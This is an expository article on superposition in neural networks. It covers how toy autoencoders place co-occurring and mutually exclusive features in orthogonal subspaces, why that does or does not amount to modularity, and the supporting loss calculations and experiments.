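# Orthogonal subspaces for correlated features as modularity within superposition

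## Superposition, correlated features and what would count as a module

In superposition, a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this picture contains fur" or "this text is in French". Superposition is studied in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain trained networks by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks that show superposition. They noticed that features which occur together tended to get orthogonal directions, while mutually exclusive features tended to share dimensions. This looks like a kind of modularity, but whether it is depends on what exactly is separate from what, and on how strictly "module" is defined.

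### Features as directions

The activation of a layer is a vector h of m numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength xᵢ with which its feature is present. Word embeddings are the classic illustration: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had their own direction. There is still no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Toy models avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

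Feature directions need not line up with neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features that lie along two neuron axes and are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Evidence of superposition therefore has to come from overlap between directions, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is not enough on its own. In a transformer's residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to, the axes have no special status, so one has to look at directions anyway.

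A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that are almost at right angles can be exponential in m. Superposition uses these nearly perpendicular directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) connects the idea to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero signal from few measurements. Counting directions is a loose criterion, though, because one can assign a thousand directions to a small layer without anyone being able to read the values back. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that every feature in the set overlap with at least one other and that a single decoder recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

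The price of overlap is interference. To read feature i out of the activation, take the dot product of h with wᵢ:

wᵢ·h = |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ

The term with xᵢ is the signal, and the sum is interference from the other active features. Features that are off contribute nothing, which is why superposition suits sparse features, which are rarely on. Small overlaps can still add up. If k features are active with strengths of at most 1, and no two directions overlap by more than μ, the interference can reach about kμ. Interference can also be constructive. Prieto and colleagues give the example of "December" and "Christmas", words that tend to appear in the same passages. If their directions overlap positively, the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other.

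### The toy autoencoder and the matrix WᵀW

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. The one that Elhage and colleagues used takes n features, compresses them into m < n dimensions by h = Wx, and reconstructs them as

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by the transpose Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature direction, which performs the read-out above for all features at once. The bias b adds one constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x', weighted by each feature's importance.

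WᵀW is a table with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal entry for feature i is the squared length of wᵢ, which is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The entry in row i and column j is wᵢ·wⱼ, the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the read-out of feature i. A zero entry means that the two are orthogonal. A negative entry is harmless whenever feature i is off, because ReLU sets the result to zero. A positive entry produces a false signal. A negative bias can remove a small false signal, but it also shrinks true signals.

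Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension with W = [1, −1]. WᵀW then has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, and how much error this overlap causes depends on how often the features are on together. When only one feature is on, the read-outs are 1 for that feature and −1 for the other, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. When both are fully on, they cancel, so h is zero and the input is indistinguishable from one with neither feature on.

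Whether two subspaces are orthogonal depends on the choice of inner product. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying any invertible linear map to an embedding, and its inverse to the next weights, gives an identical model. Such a map can change the angles between features, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) calls overlap metric-dependent for this reason. In the toy autoencoder, the architecture settles the choice. Rotating the hidden space leaves WᵀW unchanged, but stretching or skewing it does not, so a skewed copy could no longer decode with the transpose of its own encoder. Later layers of a transformer read with their own weights, so using the ordinary dot product there needs more justification.

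### Features that occur together, and features that exclude each other

A co-occurring set is a group of features that switch on and off together. Elhage and colleagues, who call it a correlated feature set, imagine an image classifier with one set for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). In their synthetic data, a single random draw decides whether the whole set is on. When it is on, each feature has its own random strength between 0 and 1, independent of the others. Because these strengths are independent, a network that kept only their sum could not recover how much fur or ear was present.

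In a mutually exclusive group, at most one feature is active at a time. Researchers who study toy models call this an anticorrelated feature set, and generate it by leaving the whole group off with some fixed probability and otherwise switching on one member at random. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that language is full of such groups. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it is not Bob. They compare the group to a variable in a program and its members to the variable's possible values.

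*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together, such as "breed of dog" with one slot per breed. By that definition, a simple group of mutually exclusive features is reducible, although Huang and Hahn liken their groups to the irreducible features of Engels and colleagues. Exclusion alone therefore does not make a group a natural unit. One also needs to know whether the network treats its members as values of one variable.

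The two kinds of structure can also involve the same features. For example, brown fur and white fur may exclude each other, while fur of either colour occurs together with ears.

### Orthogonal subspaces and blocks

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin, and the span of a group of features is the smallest subspace that contains all their directions. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other. Engels and colleagues use a weaker condition, δ-orthogonality, which requires the dot product of any unit vector from one subspace with any unit vector from the other to have an absolute value of at most δ. An orthogonal block is a group of features whose span is orthogonal to the span of all other features.

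Take three dimensions and five features. A, B and C lie in the horizontal plane, 120 degrees apart; D points straight up and E straight down. All directions have length 1. WᵀW is then:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| B | −½ | 1 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| C | −½ | −½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The plane is one block and the vertical line is the other. Features overlap only within a block. If B and D are active together, ReLU returns exactly B and D. If A and B are active together, each comes back at half strength. The arrangement works perfectly if no two features in the same block are ever active together, and badly otherwise.

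The tips of the five arrows form a triangular bipyramid, which is two pyramids joined at their bases. This shape is the tegum product of a triangle and a pair of opposite points, so Elhage and colleagues call the blocks tegum factors. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same structure as a block-semiorthogonal embedding matrix.

### Three claims about what is separate

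With these terms in hand, "the network puts correlated features in orthogonal subspaces" turns out to cover three different claims:

1. The members of a co-occurring set are orthogonal to each other.
2. Each mutually exclusive group has a subspace of its own, orthogonal to those of the other groups.
3. Each co-occurring set has a subspace of its own, orthogonal to those of the other sets.

Only (2) and (3) describe blocks. For example, suppose four features lie in a plane, with fur pointing east, ears north, windows west and doors south. Fur is at right angles to ears, and windows to doors, so (1) holds perfectly. But the animal features span the whole plane, and so do the building features. The east–west and north–south lines are blocks, but each contains one animal feature and one building feature.

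Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement in (1) a local almost-orthogonal basis, where "local" means within a narrow set of inputs. For example, an analyst who studied only animal pictures could treat the active features as if there were no superposition, and use simple tools such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Elhage and colleagues warn that this is not enough for safety claims, which have to hold over the full range of inputs and beyond it.

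In a network in superposition, (1) and (3) cannot both hold exactly for all features. If the features within every co-occurring set were orthogonal to each other, and every set were orthogonal to every other set, then all the features would be mutually orthogonal, and there could be no more features than dimensions. So if the features within each set are perfectly orthogonal, some features in different sets must overlap, which is evidence against the sets having separate subspaces.

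Claim (2) does not have this problem, because features can overlap within each exclusive group, where overlap causes little interference. It also implies right angles between features that are active together but come from different groups, such as "the previous token is 'the'" and "the subject is Alice", which is probably why people conflate it with (1). *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) defines a similar idea, a factored representation, which gives each part of the process that generates the data its own orthogonal subspace. A part with three hidden states needs two dimensions, since the probabilities of the states sum to 1. N such parts need 2N dimensions, whereas a representation of all joint combinations would need 3ᴺ − 1. The states of one part are mutually exclusive, so the proposal belongs with (2).

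### Four tests for a module

A module is a part of the representation that is separate from the rest, has a coherent role, and can change without disturbing the rest, so orthogonality alone does not make a subspace a module. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) treats modularity as a separate question from superposition. Superposition concerns how features share dimensions, while modularity, as the paper uses the term, concerns whether one computation can fail while another continues. The paper also distinguishes three levels at which modules might exist: disjoint sets of neurons, orthogonal subspaces that a rotation reveals, and subspaces that only a more general linear map can separate. An orthogonal block is a candidate at the second level, and four tests help determine whether it is a module.

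The split has to be a true partition. Saha and colleagues divide the space into non-overlapping subspaces for two target functions plus a residual for everything else. Rotating the space and dividing its coordinates into groups always produces a partition, so the requirement is meaningful only if each feature must also lie within one part. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses a related measure for modules made of neurons, called isolation, which is the share of the connection weight touching a module that stays inside it. A partition lets an auditor inspect one part at a time without counting anything twice or leaving anything out.

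A module's content has to be coherent. The block containing fur and windows meets the geometric requirement but is useless as an explanation, whereas a block for the identity of the previous token has a role that can be stated in a phrase. If blocks are coherent, an auditor can label a subspace once and rely on the label across inputs.

Interventions on a module have to stay contained, so that someone editing the model can change one behaviour without damaging others. Saha and colleagues borrow the standard of double dissociation from neuroscience, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. Subspace patching is a gentler intervention. It replaces the part of an activation that lies in one subspace with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Orthogonality does not guarantee containment, since a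 later layer can combine information from two orthogonal subspaces.

Finally, someone must be able to find the block without knowing the features beforehand. In a toy model one can read it off WᵀW, but in a language model one has only the activations. Huang and Hahn use an example with a plane and a line to explain why activations might suffice. If the features in each group exclude one another, the data projected onto the correct plane fall on three rays, and each point has close neighbours. On a wrongly chosen plane, the points spread out and their neighbours are further away. The methods of Saha and colleagues learn from labelled tasks or from pairs of inputs that differ in one chosen respect, so they can be used to confirm a module that somebody already suspects. An auditor would also want to find unsuspected modules, because the dangerous behaviour may be one that nobody thought to look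 for.

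## Why a reconstruction loss separates features that occur together

The toy autoencoder minimises only squared reconstruction error, so if it separates co-occurring features, the reason must lie in that error. An example with four features in two dimensions is enough to show how.

### Four features on two axes

Features A₁ and A₂ form one set, and B₁ and B₂ form another. Every feature's direction has length 1, the bias is zero, and all features are equally important. Each active feature's strength is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The four directions lie at the ends of two perpendicular axes. Features on different axes do not affect each other's read-out, so all the error comes from features that share an axis. The only remaining choice is which features are opposite each other.

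Suppose the two features on one axis have strengths a and b. The activation along that axis is a − b, the read-outs are a − b and b − a, and ReLU sets the negative one to zero. If a is larger, the first feature is reconstructed as a − b and the second as 0, so both are too low by b. If b is larger, both are too low by a. The squared error is therefore 2·min(a, b)², which is 0 if only one feature is on.

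The minimum exceeds t only if both strengths do, which has probability (1 − t)². Its density is therefore 2(1 − t), and

E[min(a, b)²] = ∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

So an axis adds an average of 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 to the loss when both of its features are on, and nothing otherwise. Correlations between features affect the loss only by changing how often two features on the same axis are on together.

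Let A = {A₁, A₂} and B = {B₁, B₂} be sets of features that occur together, where each set is active with probability p, independently of the other. When both features on an axis are active, the expected loss on that axis is 1/3. If A₁ sits opposite A₂ and B₁ opposite B₂, this happens on each axis with probability p, so the total expected loss is 2 × p × 1/3 = 2p/3. If A₁ sits opposite B₁ and A₂ opposite B₂, it happens only when both sets are active, which has probability p², so the total is 2p²/3. At p = 0.05, the first arrangement has an expected loss of 0.033 and the second 0.0017, which is 20 times smaller.

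Now suppose A and B are groups of two features each, and the two members of a group are never on together. Each group is on independently with probability p, so each member is on with probability p/2. If the two members of each group point in opposite directions, the loss is 0. If A₁ is instead opposite B₁, and A₂ opposite B₂, each pair is on together with probability (p/2)² = p²/4, and the total loss over the two axes is 2 × p²/4 × 1/3 = p²/6.

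| Data | Members of the same set opposite | Members of different sets opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurring sets | 2p/3 (0.033 at p = 0.05) | 2p²/3 (0.0017) |
| Mutually exclusive groups | 0 | p²/6 (0.0004) |
| Independent features, each on with probability p | 2p²/3 (0.0017) | 2p²/3 (0.0017) |

Every way of pairing independent features in opposite directions gives the same reconstruction loss. Correlation makes the losses differ, and the loss is lowest when the features in each pair are rarely active together.

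For sets of co-occurring features, the best arrangement makes the features within each set orthogonal without giving either set its own subspace, as in the example of fur, ears, windows and doors. The best arrangement gives each group its own axis when the groups are mutually exclusive.

### When partners merge

The comparison so far assumes that every direction keeps its full length. Without that assumption, putting partners at opposite ends of an axis looks even worse. It adds 1/3 to the loss each time the set is on, and dropping one partner altogether adds the same amount, because E[b²] = 1/3.

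A better way to fit two partners into one dimension is to merge them by giving both the same direction, with squared length 1/2. Each read-out is then (a + b)/2, so the squared error is (a − b)²/2, which averages 1/12. Two merged sets on perpendicular axes have an average loss of 2 × p × 1/12 = p/6. At p = 0.05 this is 0.0083, five times the loss from keeping the partners apart, but above p = 1/4 merging gives the lower loss. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar switch in trained models as features became less sparse.

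The argument for right angles also assumes that partners vary in strength independently. If A₁ and A₂ always had the same strength, the merged version would reconstruct both exactly. Real features may fall between these two extremes. Prieto and colleagues found that networks use constructive interference more when dimensions are scarce or training penalises large weights.

### Many small subspaces or one large one

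The example produced blocks partly because it placed the features on axes from the start. A network with 1,000 features and 100 dimensions could instead spread the features over the whole space, so that nearly every pair overlaps a little. In *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, Jermyn (2022) tried to work out when splitting the space is better.

Suppose n features have to fit into d dimensions. Divide the space into k orthogonal subspaces, each with n/k features and d/k dimensions. Jermyn assumed that the loss is a sum over pairs of features, in which each pair contributes an amount ℓ that is zero at right angles and grows with overlap. Only pairs within a subspace contribute, and there are about n²/2k of them, so a larger k means fewer interfering pairs. But it also means less room in each subspace. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about how many nearly perpendicular vectors fit into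 a space, suggests a typical overlap of

ε ∝ √(k · ln(n/k) / d)

which grows with k.

Whether many small subspaces are better than one large one depends on how steeply ℓ rises with ε. Let α be the loss's sensitivity to overlap, so that a 1% increase in ε raises ℓ by about α%. Ignoring the logarithm, the total loss is then proportional to (1/k) × k^(α/2). If α is below 2, many small subspaces are better because having fewer pairs outweighs the larger overlaps. One large subspace is better if α is above 2, since the worst overlaps then dominate the loss.

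The post originally gave a closed formula for the best k. A reader, Aryan Bhatt, pointed out that k rose with α in this formula, which contradicted the post's conclusion. Jermyn found that the approximation had left out a cubic term that matters when overlaps are large. He struck out the derivation and solved the problem numerically for n = 100,000 and d = 10,000. In the corrected version, the best k falls as α rises and reaches 1 when α is slightly above 2.

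The argument still holds in the same direction after the correction, but it applies to fewer cases. The corrected condition is ε²/2 − ε³/3 ≥ 4·ln(n/k)/(d/k), and in this example no ε below 1 satisfies it once k exceeds about 55. The calculation only covers subspaces of roughly 180 dimensions or more, so it doesn't apply to the blocks in small toy models, which have one, two or three dimensions.

Jermyn used the same argument to explain why sparser features should lead to fewer, larger subspaces. If features are so sparse that an input rarely contains more than one, the network can use a negative bias to remove small false signals. Small overlaps then add almost nothing to the loss, while large ones still increase it, which corresponds to a high α. With dense features, many features interfere at once, so the average interference matters more, which corresponds to a low α. This agrees with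 what Elhage and colleagues observed, although their models had no superposition when features were fully dense.

### Does interference have a fixed total?

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, was puzzled that a network would split its space, since this gives up a lot of freedom. In the comments on the post, he guessed that something like a conservation law fixes the total interference, and that the network only controls how it is distributed.

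For squared overlaps this guess is nearly exact. Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, give a short proof of Welch's bound, which says that for n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions,

Σᵢ,ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n²/d

The two sides are equal exactly when WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means the vectors cover all directions evenly. Such a set is called a unit norm tight frame.

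With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the minimum is 10,000. The vectors' products with themselves account for 1,000 of this, which leaves 9,000 for interference. If 500 features go into one 50-dimensional subspace and 500 into another, each half has a minimum of 500²/50 = 5,000, so the total is again 10,000. The split spreads the same interference over about half as many pairs, so their squared overlaps are about twice as large on average. If the loss adds up squared overlaps, the two arrangements have the same loss, which is why the switch in Jermyn's argument comes near α = 2.

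Mixon and colleagues also prove that every local minimum of this total is a global minimum. Gradient descent on it should therefore find an evenly spread set of vectors, but nothing pushes it towards the special cases that split into blocks. If a trained network forms blocks, the cause must be a difference between its loss and a sum of squared overlaps.

### Right angles without a partition

Nanda also questioned whether a network that benefits from many right angles needs blocks to get them. Eight vectors in a plane, spaced 45 degrees apart, include many perpendicular pairs, but no group of them is orthogonal to all the others. A network could do something similar in more dimensions by combining several complete sets of orthogonal vectors at arbitrary angles to each other.

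Jermyn accepted the point and compared how many orthogonal pairs two arrangements of n features give, counting each pair in both orders. Splitting the features into k orthogonal subspaces gives n²(1 − 1/k) pairs. Grouping them into n/d overlapping sets, with the features in each set orthogonal to one another, gives about nd. For n = 1,000, d = 100 and k = 2, the counts are 500,000 and 100,000. Jermyn added that some other arrangement might do better than either.

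Nanda had already suggested placing the features along d perpendicular axes, several to an axis. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, confirms that no arrangement has more orthogonal pairs, because at most d directions can all be perpendicular to each other. With 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, this arrangement gives 990,000 ordered pairs. But each axis then holds ten features, at least five of which point the same way, and a network with directions of equal length could not tell those apart. Training therefore can't be maximising the number of right angles, even though a partition has many of them.

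A better explanation uses the sign of the overlap, which both the pair count and Welch's bound ignore. Elhage and colleagues point out that negative overlap adds no loss on inputs with only one active feature. If most non-empty inputs are of this kind, a good arrangement should avoid positive overlaps but can have any number of negative ones.

If no two features have a positive overlap, they must fall into orthogonal blocks. With more features than dimensions, some weighted sum of the directions, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Moving the terms with negative weights to the other side gives two positively weighted sums that equal the same vector u. The squared length of u is then a positively weighted sum of overlaps between features on opposite sides. None of these overlaps is positive, so u must be zero. Some group of directions therefore cancels out when added with positive weights.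 Any feature outside this group has a dot product of zero with the cancelling sum. No term in that product is positive, so every term is zero and the feature is orthogonal to the whole group.

The simplest such groups are an opposite pair on a line, a triangle in a plane and a tetrahedron in three dimensions, each with one more feature than dimensions. This accounts for several of the shapes in toy models. It also partly answers Nanda, whose eight vectors in a plane are not a counterexample here because neighbours overlap positively. But d dimensions can hold at most 2d features without positive overlaps, so the proof doesn't apply when there are more. For instance, five features in a plane form a pentagon in which neighbours overlap by about 0.31.

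### Capacity and efficient embeddings

A different line of theory asks how much of a dimension each feature receives. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* defines the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Elhage and colleagues call this quantity dimensionality. A feature orthogonal to all others has capacity 1, and a feature the network ignores has capacity 0. Each member of an opposite pair has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each member of a triangle has capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. In the earlier example with a triangle in a plane and a pair on a vertical line, the capacities add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the number of dimensions.

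Total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions, but it can be lower. For example, two unit vectors at 45 degrees in a plane have capacity 2/3 each, for a total of 4/3 out of a possible 2. The paper calls an embedding efficient if it reaches the limit, and proves that this happens exactly when the embedding is block-semiorthogonal. In such an embedding, the features split into orthogonal blocks and cover all directions evenly within each block.

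Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a compact proof of the part that matters here, using the matrix F = WWᵀ. The denominator of Cᵢ equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ. Assuming that the features span the space, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ), and therefore Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ

The right-hand side summed over all features is d. The capacities can only add up to d if every inequality is an equality, which requires Fwᵢ = λwᵢ for some number λ. Each feature is then an eigenvector of F, a direction that F stretches without turning. Because F is symmetric, eigenvectors with different λ are orthogonal, so features with different λ lie in orthogonal subspaces. For features of length 1, λ is the number of features per dimension, which is 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the pair.

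The theorem is weaker evidence for modularity than it may seem, because a single block containing every feature also satisfies it. Grouping features by λ can also miss a finer partition. Twenty opposite pairs on twenty perpendicular axes all have λ = 2, so the proof puts them into one cluster, although each pair is a block. Capacity depends only on squared overlaps, so it can't explain why one feature shares a block with another. Explaining that requires knowing how often they are on together.

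Ivanov and colleagues checked whether networks are efficient, but only in toy models. They trained 3,200 autoencoders with 1,024 independent features and found that total capacity came close to the number of dimensions throughout, with slight shortfalls when features were very sparse.

### Why the quadratic model forms one block

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* also contains a model that is efficient but has no useful partition. The task is to compute a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network squares the output of each neuron, adds up the results and adds a bias, but it has fewer neurons than there are features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss at the best bias is

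(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where κ is the average of xᵢ⁴. Sparse features have a large κ. If a feature is on 5% of the time and its active values are uniform around zero, κ is 36. At κ = 3 or below, the best network has no superposition, and each feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

In this loss, interference is a sum of squared overlaps, and the sign of an overlap makes no difference. One can rewrite the sum using only the lengths and capacities of the features:

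2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² = 2 Σᵢ |wᵢ|⁴ (1/Cᵢ − 1)

The loss no longer depends on which features interfere with which. More capacity for any feature always lowers the loss, so the best embedding is efficient and therefore block-semiorthogonal. At the optimum, however, the ratio of squared length to capacity, λ, is the same for every feature in superposition, so all of these features can share one block. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* reports that they always do. The only features outside this block are those that the network represents fully, each with its own dimension.

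One large block makes the network harder to inspect, because every axis mixes many features. If the blocks are small, one can rotate the axes so that each axis mixes only a few.

The paper suggests that the autoencoder differs because it benefits from the freedom that small blocks give over the lengths of the directions. A single large block allows any division of capacity, but that division fixes the directions' relative lengths. With many small blocks, the capacities in each block have to add up to a whole number, but each block can be scaled separately. This may be part of the reason, but Elhage and colleagues also found small blocks when all features were equally important and equally sparse, and in that case there is little need for different lengths. The treatment of negative overlap seems a more likely cause, since the autoencoder can often remove it without increasing the loss and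 the quadratic model can't.

### Many features and few dimensions

Small blocks work well when there are about two features per dimension. With 2d independent features in opposite pairs, the loss is d × p²/3, and features on other axes don't interfere with a pair. Language models probably have far more features per dimension. Researchers have extracted millions of feature directions from layers with thousands of dimensions.

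Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, study the same autoencoder with many independent features. One setting has 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average. Their theory treats the represented features as nearly random directions whose average squared overlap is the smallest that Welch's bound allows, and the interference on each read-out as Gaussian noise. With these assumptions and no blocks, the theory predicts both the loss of trained networks and the number of features they represent fairly well. The predicted loss is slightly too high when all features are represented, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the finite size of the networks.

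The good fit does not rule out blocks, because blocks would hardly affect the loss in this regime. If the space is split into two halves, each feature receives interference from about 25 active features instead of 50, but the squared overlaps are twice as large, so the variance of the noise is the same. There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect a partition when features are independent, there are many per dimension, and many are active at once.

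This changes when features form groups whose members are mutually exclusive, because overlap can then be placed where it does little harm. If the 1,000 features in 100 dimensions form 50 groups of 20 alternatives, such as 50 variables with 20 possible values each, then each group can have its own plane, with its members spaced evenly around a circle. For unit vectors, the total squared overlap is still 50 × 20²/2 = 10,000, the minimum that Welch's bound allows, but all of the overlap is between features that are never on together.

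If every active feature has strength 1, the autoencoder can reconstruct this data perfectly. Neighbours on the circle overlap strongly, so an active feature produces false signals for the features next to it, but the network can remove these with longer directions and a negative bias. If the directions have squared length R² and the bias is 1 − R², the output for the active feature is exactly 1, and the outputs for all other members of its group are 0 as long as R²(1 − cos 18°) ≥ 1, which requires an R² of about 20 or more. All 50 groups can be active at once without interfering with each other. If strengths vary, the negative bias distorts weak signals and the reconstruction is no longer exact. A penalty on large weights would also discourage this solution.

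The most dependable prediction is therefore that sparse features that occur together and vary independently should be close to orthogonal, while overlap should occur mainly between mutually exclusive features. Whether separate blocks form, and how large they are, depends on how the loss treats negative and small overlaps, the number of features per dimension, and how much the features' strengths vary.

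## Small autoencoders with known features

In an experimental counterpart to the four-feature calculation, Elhage and colleagues trained several autoencoders with two hidden dimensions on two sets of two co-occurring features. They plotted the four learned directions as points in the plane, then rotated and reflected the plots until the solutions lined up. The two features in each set were represented at right angles. When the data instead had two groups of two mutually exclusive features, the features in each group pointed in opposite directions.

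Both results match the arrangements with the lowest calculated loss. But they are an easy test, because four features fit on two axes with overlap only between opposites. Harder cases have more features per dimension, larger sets, or correlations from real data.

### Three pairs in a plane

Two perpendicular axes have room for only four features, one at each end, so a third co-occurring pair does not fit. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on three such pairs, the six features formed a hexagon, with the features in each pair next to each other. Six independent features would not form a hexagon in the same space, as they point out, so the correlations must cause this arrangement.

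It may seem odd that features with separate strengths end up as neighbours. Neighbours in a hexagon have a positive overlap, which produces a false signal whenever one is on and the other off. But partners are never on alone. Suppose the hexagon is regular, the bias is zero, and one pair is on with strengths a and b. If every direction has squared length 2/3, the read-outs of the two partners are

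(2/3)(a + b/2) and (2/3)(b + a/2)

If a = b, both read-outs are exact, and a third of each comes from the partner. If the strengths differ, each read-out is off by a third of the difference, and one feature from another pair receives a false signal of the same size. With strengths drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 3 × 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/18, or about 0.06. Merging the partners into a single direction gives 1/12, about 0.08, and placing them opposite each other gives at least 5/12, about 0.42.

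This calculation covers only inputs on which one pair is active, so it applies when pairs are rarely on. As they become more active, merging takes over. A merged pair stores (a + b)/√2, its first principal component, and loses (a − b)/√2. Elhage and colleagues varied how often the pairs were on and found roughly these ranges:

| Share of inputs on which a pair is on | Result |
|---|---|
| up to 0.05 | no pair merged |
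| 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | all three pairs merged |
| above 0.5 | closest to plain principal component analysis (PCA) |

For two pairs in two dimensions, merging gave the lower calculated loss only at frequencies above 0.25. With a third pair in the same space, the first merger appeared at about 0.05, so merging depends on crowding as well as frequency.

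A single merged pair is weak evidence of correlation in the data, though. Elhage and colleagues also saw occasional mergers that they attributed to failed optimisation. Shi and colleagues point to an exact calculation by Tom McGrath in which two features in one dimension can merge without being correlated, provided both are important and often active.

### Larger sets fill the whole space

The phrase "local almost-orthogonal basis" comes from a larger experiment in which Elhage and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten hidden dimensions on two sets of ten co-occurring features. The network stored twice as many features as it had dimensions, but WᵀW showed that the features within each set were nearly orthogonal.

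Ten mutually orthogonal directions span a ten-dimensional space, so the first set and the second set each occupy all ten dimensions. If the first set described animals and the second buildings, removing the animal features by deleting the part of the activation that lies in their span would delete the whole activation, including the building features. The experiment is good evidence for claim (1), that the members of a co-occurring set are orthogonal to each other, but it is a counterexample to claim (3), that each such set has its own subspace.

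If all directions have length 1 and each set is exactly orthogonal, the ten-by-ten table of overlaps between the two sets is itself an orthogonal matrix, so the squares in each row add up to 1. Training can change how an animal feature's squared overlap is distributed among the building features, but not the total. With a zero bias, the reconstruction has no false signals on animal pictures only if no overlap is positive. The only orthogonal matrices without positive entries have a single −1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The best arrangement by this criterion is therefore ten opposite pairs, each with one animal feature and one building feature.

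Elhage and colleagues also produced this arrangement in a smaller experiment, where it can be seen directly. They trained networks with three hidden dimensions on two sets of three co-occurring features. The six feature directions formed an octahedron, whose corners are the ends of three perpendicular axes, and each axis had one feature from each set. Training reached this shape in stages visible in the loss curve, moving from a linear solution like PCA to the better non-linear one. The route varied between runs, but the octahedron seemed to be a strong attractor.

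Each axis of the octahedron is an orthogonal block, or tegum factor. When Elhage and colleagues write that correlated features often end up in different tegum factors, they mean that the individual features of a correlated set go to different factors, not that each set gets a factor to itself.

Like the block containing fur and windows, these blocks fail the coherence test. Ivanov and colleagues call this kind of sharing incidental interference. Their example is "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", two topics that almost never appear in the same text, so a network can store them in the same dimensions even though they are unrelated. They contrast this with structural interference, where features share a subspace because they are related, as the days of the week are.

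### Groups of alternatives

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate a meaningful partition with a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on a perpendicular line. The partition is meaningful if the triangle holds "rock", "paper" and "scissors" and the line holds "heads" and "tails". They constructed this example rather than finding it in a trained network. Huang and Hahn trained networks to test whether such groups end up in separate subspaces.

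This experiment used the same autoencoder with 40 features and 12 hidden dimensions. The features formed two independent groups of 20, and those within a group were mutually exclusive. In each group, no feature was active on a quarter of the inputs, and on the rest one randomly chosen feature was active with a strength between 0 and 1. After training, the reconstruction left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. Features in the same group overlapped, but each group lay in its own five-dimensional subspace, orthogonal to the other group's.

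This is direct support for claim (2), that each mutually exclusive group has its own subspace. The run itself was probably not the best that the network could do. Two five-dimensional subspaces leave two of the twelve dimensions unused, and the same network left only 2.8% unexplained when the groups were off either less often or more often. Huang and Hahn list these and other variations in an appendix:

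| Group sizes | Dimensions | Chance that a group is off | Variance unexplained | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 0 | 0.028 | groups orthogonal |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.059 | groups orthogonal |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.028 | groups orthogonal |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.035 | small overlaps between groups |
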